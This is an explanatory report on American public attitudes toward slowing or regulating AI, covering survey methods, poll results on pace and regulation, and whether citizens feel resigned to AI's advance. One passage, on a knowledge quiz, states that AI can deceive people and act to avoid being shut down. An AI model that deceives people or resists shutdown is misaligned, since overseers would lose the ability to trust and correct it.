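# Public attitudes toward AI development and whether citizens believe they can constrain it

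## What surveys can show about public opinion on AI

Researchers have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. Many of their questions concern *restraint*, meaning any deliberate limit on AI development, whether by slowing, regulating, pausing or banning it. Pollsters mostly ask whether people want restraint rather than whether they think it will happen. A person can want restraint and still think that nobody will achieve it, because governments are too slow, companies are too powerful, or some other country would carry on regardless.

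In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a national US sample whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace". The answer "too quickly" doesn't show whether a respondent thinks the pace could be changed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic study of preferences on AI rules, includes a similar question in which respondents rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that AI "requires regulation". This measures whether they think regulation is needed, not whether they think it is feasible. Pew came closer to measuring feasibility when it asked how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively. But a respondent who answers "none" might think that the government is incompetent, that it is beholden to the companies, or that nobody could regulate AI, and evidence against one of these beliefs would not refute the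 others.

### Concern, support, belief and action

Headlines tend to conflate four attitudes: concern, support for restraint, belief that restraint is possible, and willingness to act. Suppose that planners propose a road through a town. A resident may worry about the noise and traffic, and she may want the council to reject the plan. Whether she thinks the council still could reject it, and whether she would give up an evening to attend the hearing, are separate questions. Many people worry about a road and want it anyway because the present traffic is worse. Others oppose it but assume that a ministry settled the matter years ago. Wanting a say over the road while believing that you cannot have one is *resignation*.

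Researchers have studied public opinions about AI far more than people's readiness to act on them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 189 studies of public opinion from 2014 to 2023, taken from AI SHARE, a database that Purdue University built with several partners. Of the survey questions in those studies, 88% concerned what people know or believe to be true, 4% how they feel and 7% how they behave. Dreksler, Law and colleagues also caution against inferring behaviour from opinions, since someone may dislike a use of AI without letting that affect how they vote.

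### Personal, collective and proxy efficacy

Whether people think AI development can be constrained depends partly on who would do the constraining. In *Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura described three ways people exert influence: alone, through others who have the means to act for them, and together. A belief that one of these ways works is a belief in efficacy.

*Personal efficacy* is the belief that one's own actions can affect an outcome. A householder on the route of a planned road has it if she thinks that refusing to sell her garden would force the planners to move the road. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that people acting together can affect an outcome. Her neighbours have it if they think that three hundred of them at the hearing would stop the road. *Proxy efficacy* is the belief that someone else, such as a government or a company, can and will act on one's behalf.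 A resident who never goes to hearings has it if he trusts the town's councillor to fight the road. This trust can be misplaced even if the councillor has the votes to stop the road, since he might not use them if a relative would profit from building it.

Few people have the kind of personal stake in AI development that a homeowner has in a road planned through their garden. One citizen has almost no effect on the technology, so people who say they cannot personally influence it may be right. They may still believe that a mass movement or a law could. This distinction is awkward to ask about in English, because the "you" in "Can you influence how AI develops?" may mean one person or the whole public, and respondents have to guess which.

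Bandura's theory predicts that people who doubt their own influence will not act. According to another of his articles, *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy*, people "have little incentive to act" unless they believe that their actions have effects. A single survey cannot test that prediction very well. If people who doubt their influence do less, the doubt may have kept them from acting, or they may have had no wish to act and used the doubt to justify it.

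### Who answers

For a *probability sample*, the pollster picks people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew, for example, draws home addresses and writes to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. An *opt-in sample* consists of volunteers, who often join through an online advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. The pollster usually then *weights* the answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

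Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that such panels include too many civically engaged people. People who vote and answer surveys presumably have more faith in their own influence than people who do neither, so even a good sample may understate how many people think they can't constrain AI.

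Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the reward. In December 2023 *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov published an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to call the Holocaust a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged the result almost certainly wrong. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, such respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve", which would inflate support for nearly any proposal, including a ban on AI. The *Q&A* also says that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the broad opinions of all adults, and that the problems arise with young people and rare behaviours. Writing to a legislator about AI is probably a rare behaviour, so opt-in figures on activism deserve less trust than opt-in figures on whether AI is moving too fast.

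AI has recently created another problem for surveys. Sean Westwood built a program that poses as a survey respondent, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person (abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the problem and treats distinct risks as one. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies, and another used to advise the company.

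Of 112 studies in the AI SHARE database, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments. But nearly all the database's surveys come from academic papers, so these figures describe the research literature better than they describe national polls.

### How exact the numbers are

The *margin of error* expresses how far a random sample may stray from the whole population by luck alone. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, at the conventional 95% confidence level, it is

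$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers 1,320 US adults on a probability panel. Its reported margin of error is 3.48 percentage points, so if half the sample chose an answer, the true share probably lies between about 46.5% and 53.5%. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of at most 2.7 points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,320) ≈ 0.027). The reported margin is larger because weighting makes a sample behave like a smaller one. The design effect, which measures how much weighting increases the variance, is 1.67 here, and multiplying 2.7 by its square root gives about 3.5.

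Comparisons between groups or answers have a larger margin of error than a single percentage from the full sample. Pew Research Center advises roughly doubling the margin to judge the gap between two answers to one question, and puts the margin for a subgroup of 160 people at about 8 points. A five-point difference between young and old people in an ordinary poll may be only sampling error.

The margin of error formula assumes random selection. For opt-in polls, some firms instead publish a "credibility interval", which is written the same way (plus or minus three, say) but depends on assumptions in the pollster's statistical model. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, tells the public in *Understanding a credibility interval* not to rely on it as they would on a margin of error. Neither figure covers errors caused by the questions.

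### How the question changes the answer

Those errors can be much larger than three points. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 Pew survey in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% did. The second version is a *trade-off question*, which pairs a policy with a possible downside. Trade-off questions about AI usually pair a slowdown with the risk of falling behind China.

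A trade-off question names one downside of a policy and omits others, including the downsides of doing nothing, so the lower support it finds is not necessarily people's considered view. Some respondents will also doubt that the stated downside would happen, and the percentage doesn't show how many of them answered as though it would. The difference between support with and without the stated downside indicates how firmly people hold the preference.

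To isolate the effect of wording, Pew often writes two versions of a question and gives each to a random half of the sample. Because the halves are random, a significant difference in the answers can be attributed to the wording. This is the simplest kind of *survey experiment*; in more elaborate ones, random groups read different articles or arguments before they answer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a related design, in which participants answered questions on subjects such as human loss of control to AI before and after reading a briefing packet. Such studies can show that a text changed opinions that day, but another survey is needed to find out whether the change lasts a month or survives an opposing argument.

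Question format and order also affect answers. Less educated and less informed respondents are more inclined to agree with any statement in a poll. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI will keep advancing whatever governments do, some of the agreement will come from this habit. Pew recommends asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements instead. When Pew asked about George W. Bush's performance first, 88% of respondents then said they were dissatisfied with the country, compared with 78% when it did not. Asking ten questions about the dangers of AI before one about regulation would likely shift answers in a similar way.

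Surveys can miss people who have no opinion, because many questions don't let them say so. Only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE offered an "I don't know" option. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, while 33% were unsure whether federal or state governments should take the lead. The difference may come from the subject or from how prominently each question offered the option, and the percentages alone don't show which. Many people have probably never considered whether a government could hold back AI, and a question without a "not sure" option will count them as hopeful or doubtful anyway.

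### What respondents mean by "AI"

One difficulty specific to surveying people about AI, according to GovAI's review, is that "AI is not just one thing". The term covers chatbots, facial recognition and driverless cars, and experts disagree about its limits. When Pew asked 5,119 Americans which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). People also mostly meant chatbots in 48 trial interviews that Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that an abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped, so Gallup defined AI by common uses and named products.

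Whether respondents think about themselves or about society may affect their answers more than which AI product they have in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults a standard question about AI's benefits and drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Those who considered only their own use were twice as likely to see more benefits than drawbacks as those who also considered society. The study is small, the firm has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss things, and respondents chose their own point of view, so those who thought about society may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that respondents could misunderstand questions about restraining AI. Someone who pictures a chatbot that helps with emails may take "slow AI down" as a threat to that chatbot, when the policy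 under discussion concerns systems that nobody has released yet.

The review found few agreed measures. Researchers had rarely tested whether their questions measure what they are meant to, and 65% of the measures in the AI SHARE studies relied on a single question, where combining several would give a steadier reading. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that answers about automation vary with the period the question specifies, such as five years or a lifetime, and that the United States had no long-running tracker of opinion on AI. Annenberg has since begun to re-interview the same people. Over four months in 2026, the correlation between a person's two answers on AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. That is respectable for a survey question, but many people still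 changed their answers.

### Who pays for the polls

Pew takes no policy positions and is funded mainly by its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts, as the Center discloses alongside *Methods 101* (2018). Its interest is in keeping a reputation for accuracy. Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. University centres need grants and publications, and striking results are easier to publish. AI companies poll the public about products they sell and governments may restrict. Campaign groups commission polls to show legislators that voters agree with them, and have little reason to publish polls that show otherwise. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that has asked Americans about efficacy and AI, studies how to communicate about social issues and is looking for messages that work.

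A poll's wording can influence its results without making them false, so it helps to read the question before the percentage. *Polling as Propaganda*, published in March 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, attacked a poll by Blue Rose Research. The poll had offered a choice between help for workers, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and incentives for companies, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF called this a false dichotomy and pointed out that the poll's last slide identified the messages that most increase support for Democrats. ITIF acknowledges its own agenda in the same article, but its complaint about the wording holds up, as anyone can check by reading the question. One option limits companies' profits while the other eliminates workers' jobs, which is a much greater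 loss. ITIF's dismissal of a question on superintelligent AI as science fiction is weaker, because leading companies are trying to build such systems and a pollster may reasonably ask what people think of that.

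## How much restraint the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said it was moving "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Two more pollsters have since asked nearly the same question. YouGov (2026) asked it for *The Economist* in early May and again three weeks later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a centre that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC. Pew and AP-NORC use probability samples, while the *Economist* polls draw on YouGov's opt-in panel. The last column below leaves out people who gave no opinion.

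| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The six-point fall in YouGov's figure over three weeks probably came from a difference in the answer options. The three answers in the first poll add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was slightly higher in the second poll. AP-NORC found more support for speeding up AI than the other polls did. It asked about AI development "in the U.S.", which may have made some respondents think of foreign competitors.

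In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. They didn't necessarily think it was developing too fast, since people can be pleasantly surprised.

### Whether the mood is stable

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. It has been between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including the latest in June 2026. The share who are more excited has halved, from 18% to 9%. The 2021 question was longer, but the jump in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used the same wording. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks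 before the December 2022 survey, so the rise in concern coincided with the months when millions of people first tried a chatbot.

Other measures have moved more. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% is mostly due to the answer options, because Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did, and Quinnipiac did not.

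In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeat interviews, the share of people who thought government had done too little about AI barely changed over four months, while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The general wish for regulation seems steadier than opinions about particular projects, which local disputes and election campaigns can shift quickly.

### From safety rules to a ban

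The mildest form of restraint is more regulation, of an unspecified kind. In a YouGov survey of 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026, 48% wanted AI to be "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more regulated". Only 4% wanted less regulation, and 11% were not sure. People also raise the subject unprompted. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults described aloud how they felt about AI, and a lack of regulation was among their most common worries.

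Support for regulation is lower when a question specifies strict rules and gives a reason to oppose them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. In that survey, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that sponsored the survey, wants the United States to stay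 ahead in technology, so its interests are unlikely to explain the result.

The question's wording may explain the result better. It referred to "maintaining" rules, which suggests that adequate rules already exist and that the alternative is to remove them. People tend to resist losing a protection more than they demand a new one. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so a respondent who wanted a password requirement counts the same as one who wanted government inspectors in every laboratory. The survey's finding that 97% think AI safety should be subject to rules is even less specific, because respondents could choose rules that companies write for themselves.

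In a 2025 Harris poll, only 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

Stronger measures would require companies to get permission before releasing a system. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates AI regulation. Some 73% supported mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release, 7% preferred to leave developers unregulated, and 20% were unsure. Respondents also preferred a ban on AI development to no regulation, but a choice between two extremes mostly shows which one people dislike more. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful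 systems, but few people would object to one when they haven't been told of any drawbacks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked about halts and bans. FLI is a campaign group, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. It published the results of a survey of 2,000 US adults as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey distinguished "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled people across a wide range of tasks, from "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at nearly everything intellectual. In this survey:

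- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.
- 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.
- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.
- 57% thought the same of expert-level AI.
- 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

A permanent ban has much less support than a pause. Bryson Gillette's full report on the survey it ran, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 30% of respondents would never allow superhuman AI and 17% would never allow expert-level AI. Most of the support for a halt is therefore for a halt "until" some condition is met. People who would lift the pause after a year of successful tests can choose that answer, and so can people who think no test could ever suffice.

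Respondents read descriptions of both kinds of AI. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which is fairly even-handed for a campaign group's survey. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they did this before answering the policy questions, it may have made them more cautious.

Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever the survey proposed. Among those who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet even more supported slow and heavily regulated development, so at least some must have supported both. The 73% and the 64% for an immediate pause are probably somewhat too high, because they come from questions that let people endorse every approach in turn. The question about superhuman AI made people pick one position, so a habit of agreeing can't easily explain its 64%.

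People can favour a halt without expecting a catastrophe. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and half disagreed. In the FLI survey, respondents rated human extinction and the concentration of power in the developer's hands almost equally as reasons not to develop superhuman AI (66% and 65%).

### Party and age

Republicans want restraint too, though usually in smaller numbers than Democrats. The Rutgers researchers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep the safety rules. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found a much wider gap in September, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was moving "too quickly".

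Part of the difference may come from politics. By then President Trump was opposing a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Polls by different firms can't establish whether Trump changed Republicans' minds. But partisans have already changed their views of AI once. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, with a Republican in the White House, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

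Young adults have become the most negative age group about AI in general, but they are less likely than the oldest adults to favour restraint. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Yet in YouGov's early May poll, 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, against 79% of those aged 65 and over. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll in which 1,002 registered voters chose whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Protection won by 80% to 19% among all voters, but only 66% of voters under 30 chose it, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. The polls didn't measure the reasons for this age gap. Young people may dislike what AI is doing to their job prospects and still think that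 innovation matters, or they may doubt that regulation would help them.

### Using AI while distrusting it

The public's demand for restraint might look insincere if judged only by people's growing use of AI. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults, also found that use had grown since 2025 while trust had stayed low.

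People can use a product and still want rules for it, just as drivers can support speed limits. The benefits of a chatbot go mostly to its user, while many of the harms that people fear would fall on everybody. A person who gave up chatbots would therefore lose the benefits and do almost nothing to reduce the harms. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* shows this split. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

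Some people also have little choice about using AI, as 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required it. Daily users in that survey were about as likely as adults overall to describe themselves as worried (48% against 50%). Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Someone could want to limit institutions' use of AI in this way without wanting its development to slow.

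Whether better-informed people want more restraint depends on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI halted until proven safe or never built, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid a shutdown, which people who already fear AI are more likely to believe. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. Their self-assessment may be unreliable. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they correctly judged 49% of statements about it, compared with 48% for all respondents.

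### How much it matters to voters

A large majority can want restraint without caring about it very much. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters care about, though about half said AI was moving too fast. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, sponsored the poll. The low ranking is more believable because the sponsor would have preferred AI to rank near the top.

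Questions that mention only AI give a different impression. In the Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, taken around the start of November 2026 and reported by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 91% said the party's next presidential candidate should have a plan for AI. Respondents can give these answers without making any other issue a lower priority. A ranking is a better guide to what would decide a vote, because respondents who put AI higher have to put issues such as inflation or health care lower.

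An issue's low priority matters less when voters can decide it by itself. In November 2026 they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data-centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The article also reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Most of the reasons people gave had little to do with the pace of AI. They mentioned environmental damage (28%), their quality of life (15%) and utility bills (10%), while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The votes show that Americans will support strong limits on something AI companies need, but not that they would stop AI research.

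The wording of a proposal also affects how much restraint people support. Navigator Research, which tests political messages, compared two rebuttals to an argument for data centres. A rebuttal in favour of allowing new data centres, with promised protections for consumers and the environment, had a net score of +44, while one in favour of efforts to "slow or stop" their construction had +4. The second rebuttal also included an attack on "tech billionaires", which may have put some people off, but the 40-point gap suggests that many who dislike data centres would settle for conditions on building them.

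People may also rank AI low on a list of issues because they think nobody can do anything about it, however much it worries them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, expected self-driving trucks to take his job and worried that AI might turn on people, as in the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve." If a pollster gave Theusch a list of 13 issues, he might well put AI near the bottom, and his answer would look the same as that of someone who wasn't worried about it.

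## The belief that AI's advance cannot be stopped

Theusch's remark combines a belief about himself, that he can do nothing to control AI, with a belief about AI, that "it's going to evolve." The second is an example of *perceived inevitability*, the belief that AI will keep advancing whatever people or governments do. Surveys have measured the first belief much better than the second, and the most careful method comes from research on online privacy.

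### Resignation about online privacy

In the early 2010s, Americans told pollsters they disliked companies collecting their data, but still handed it over for discounts. Marketers argued that people had weighed the loss of privacy and decided the discount was worth it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) proposed that many people had instead concluded that companies would get the data anyway.

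A telephone survey asked a random national sample of 1,506 adult internet users whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online," and another began "I've come to accept that I have little control" over this. The statements were read in random order so that respondents wouldn't notice the connection. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with the first and 65% with the second. Turow and colleagues counted only the 58% who agreed with both as resigned, because a person could want control and believe they had it, or have little control and not mind.

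The two totals alone would not have revealed that 58%. They add up to 149%, and a sample contains only 100% of itself, so at least 49% of people must have agreed with both statements. No more than 65% could have, because only 65% agreed with the second. In general, if *a* percent of people give one answer and *b* percent give another, the share who give both lies in the range

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 100) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

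The test can misclassify people. "I've come to accept" mixes a belief about control with a feeling about it, so a person who is furious that she has little control might disagree. People who agree with whatever an interviewer reads out also count as resigned. There can't have been many of them, though, because 91% of the same respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies secretly collecting information about them.

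The survey gives better evidence that many people are resigned than that resignation leads them to give up their data. Turow and colleagues asked people to imagine that their supermarket offered discounts in exchange for a record of all their grocery purchases, and 43% said they would accept. Of those who accepted, 57% were resigned, almost exactly the same share as in the whole sample. The correlation between being resigned and accepting the various discounts was −0.01. If resignation made people give up their data, resigned people should have accepted more often than others, and they didn't. But the survey does undermine the marketers' inference that people who trade their data approve of the exchange, since most of those who accepted wanted control over their data and thought they had little.

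Respondents who knew more about what marketers may legally do were more likely to be resigned, as were people with more education, so ignorance doesn't explain resignation either.

In a later survey of more than 2,000 Americans by Turow and other researchers, 74% were resigned to having little power over their own data, Reissman reports in *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. Nearly 80% thought it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information, so at least half of the sample must have been resigned and also wanted Congress to act urgently. Feeling powerless over their data evidently doesn't stop people from wanting a law, so this kind of resignation is a poor guide to whether they think a law could work.

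Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argued that resignation is a rational response to constant surveillance, and that companies' routine practices encourage it. Privacy settings are the clearest example. Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025) describes how companies often make opt-outs confusing and inconvenient on purpose, so people who try to use them get discouraged and the company keeps their data. Draper and Turow's argument is theoretical, and they didn't measure how much helplessness confusing settings produce. Companies may also profit from resignation they didn't intend to create.

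People can feel powerless without giving up. Christoph Lutz, Christian Pieter Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini studied the attitudes of German internet users, distinguishing between uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation. According to Grant's summary of the study in *Data Capitalism and the User* (2021), they found that people did not consider protecting their privacy entirely futile.

### How many Americans are resigned about AI

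In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that 57% thought they had "not too much" control or none, 30% thought they had some, and 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. When asked how they felt about this, 61% said they would like more control, 17% were comfortable with what they had, and 21% were not sure.

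Pew Research Center had also asked both questions in August 2024. According to its full results, the share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61% over the next ten months. The share who felt they had little or no control fell from 59% to 57%, a change too small to mean much.

The formula gives a range of 18% (57 + 61 − 100) to 57% for the share of Americans who both feel they have little control and want more, so the 57% and 61% figures don't establish that about six in ten are resigned to AI. At 18%, most of the people who feel they have little control are either comfortable with that or unsure, while at 57% all of them want more. The table applies the same calculation to some of the groups for which Kennedy and colleagues give figures.

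| Group | Little or no control | Would like more | Resigned, at least | Resigned, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 61% | 18% | 57% |
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 59% | 1% | 42% |
| Ages 30–49 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Ages 50–64 | 61% | 66% | 27% | 61% |
| Ages 65 and over | 74% | 59% | 33% | 59% |
| High school or less | 54% | 51% | 5% | 51% |
| Postgraduate degree | 62% | 69% | 31% | 62% |

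The share of people who are resigned could be close to zero among those under 30, but must be at least a third among those over 65. The possible ranges for the two groups overlap, so older people are probably, but not certainly, more resigned. The ranges for education are consistent with the 2015 privacy survey, in which better-educated people were more resigned.

Neither Pew's report nor its table of full results shows how people who gave one answer responded to the other question, so the published data don't narrow the range. If the two answers were unrelated, about 35% of adults would have given both (0.57 × 0.61). In the 2015 privacy survey the two answers were slightly correlated (about 0.2), and the same correlation here would put the resigned share near 40%. This is a guess and could easily be off by ten points, partly because Pew offered a "not sure" answer to its second question,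 which a fifth of respondents chose, whereas only 1% of the 2015 respondents said they didn't know.

Even an exact figure would not measure whether people believe AI's advance is inevitable, because both questions are about AI in the respondent's own life. A woman who can't remove AI summaries from her search engine might answer "none" to the first question and "more" to the second, and still believe that a government could halt the training of new models.

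### Approval, indifference and uncertainty

A person who uses AI at work every day without complaint may like it, not care, be undecided, or dislike it and see no point in saying so. Pew's second question only partly separates these attitudes, since the 17% who were comfortable with the control they had could be enthusiasts or people who never think about AI. Among adults over 65, 32% were not sure whether they wanted more control, compared with 12% of those under 30. Much of the powerlessness that older people report may therefore come with uncertainty about what AI is doing in their lives, and shouldn't count as resignation until they have decided they want something different.

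People's silence in front of others is even weaker evidence. *Public Anxieties About AI* (2024), a British study, began with focus groups in which 86% of participants said they had no significant concerns. An anonymous survey of 867 people and 53 interviews then found deep anxieties about jobs, privacy and who controls AI. The study attributes the difference to social pressure, since a worker who voices a worry may look weak or opposed to progress when an employer presents AI as positive and inevitable. The method probably explains part of the difference, because a questionnaire that lists specific fears will elicit more of them than an open discussion. Still, an employer would be unwise to take silence in a staff meeting as approval.

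Observers most often mistake resignation for indifference, because both lead to inaction. A Route Fifty article calls the feeling of helplessness about data collection "data disaffection" and distinguishes it from apathy, since disaffected people do care. In practice, someone who is resigned might use a new way to opt out of AI that someone indifferent will ignore.

### Asking directly whether AI can be stopped

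Pollsters have rarely asked people whether anyone could stop AI, and have come closest by asking what people expect to happen. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, very few respondents thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist, though respondents generally expected superhuman AI to take much longer. Half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and this was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. Some thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent superhuman AI, but a majority expected it to arrive.

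The survey report calls this "perceived inevitability", but the answers don't show that. People can expect superhuman AI and still believe it could be stopped. For example, someone who thinks it will arrive in forty years, after decades of strict testing, counts among those who expect it, even though they believe restraint works.

The survey is more useful for comparing what people want with what they expect. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while roughly half expected development to be quick, with minimal safeguards. So between about 23% and 50% must have held both views. This is the closest available estimate of resignation about AI development, as opposed to AI in one's own life. The estimate comes from a campaign group's survey, and its lower end is probably a little too high because the 73% is probably inflated.

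In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, which the advocacy group Public Citizen cites, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% thought that people need to keep up with its advance. At least 42% must have said both. Many of them apparently want AI to slow down but aren't counting on it. Others may have meant only that people should keep up until the slowdown comes, and some will have agreed with both out of habit.

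In 2025 the science news site Live Science invited its readers to vote on whether to halt AI, and over 1,700 responded. According to the report's headline, readers thought that nobody could stop AI any more, but the result printed beneath it was that 46% thought development must stop now because the risks are too great. These readers were giving an opinion about what should happen, and presumably many of them think a halt is still possible.

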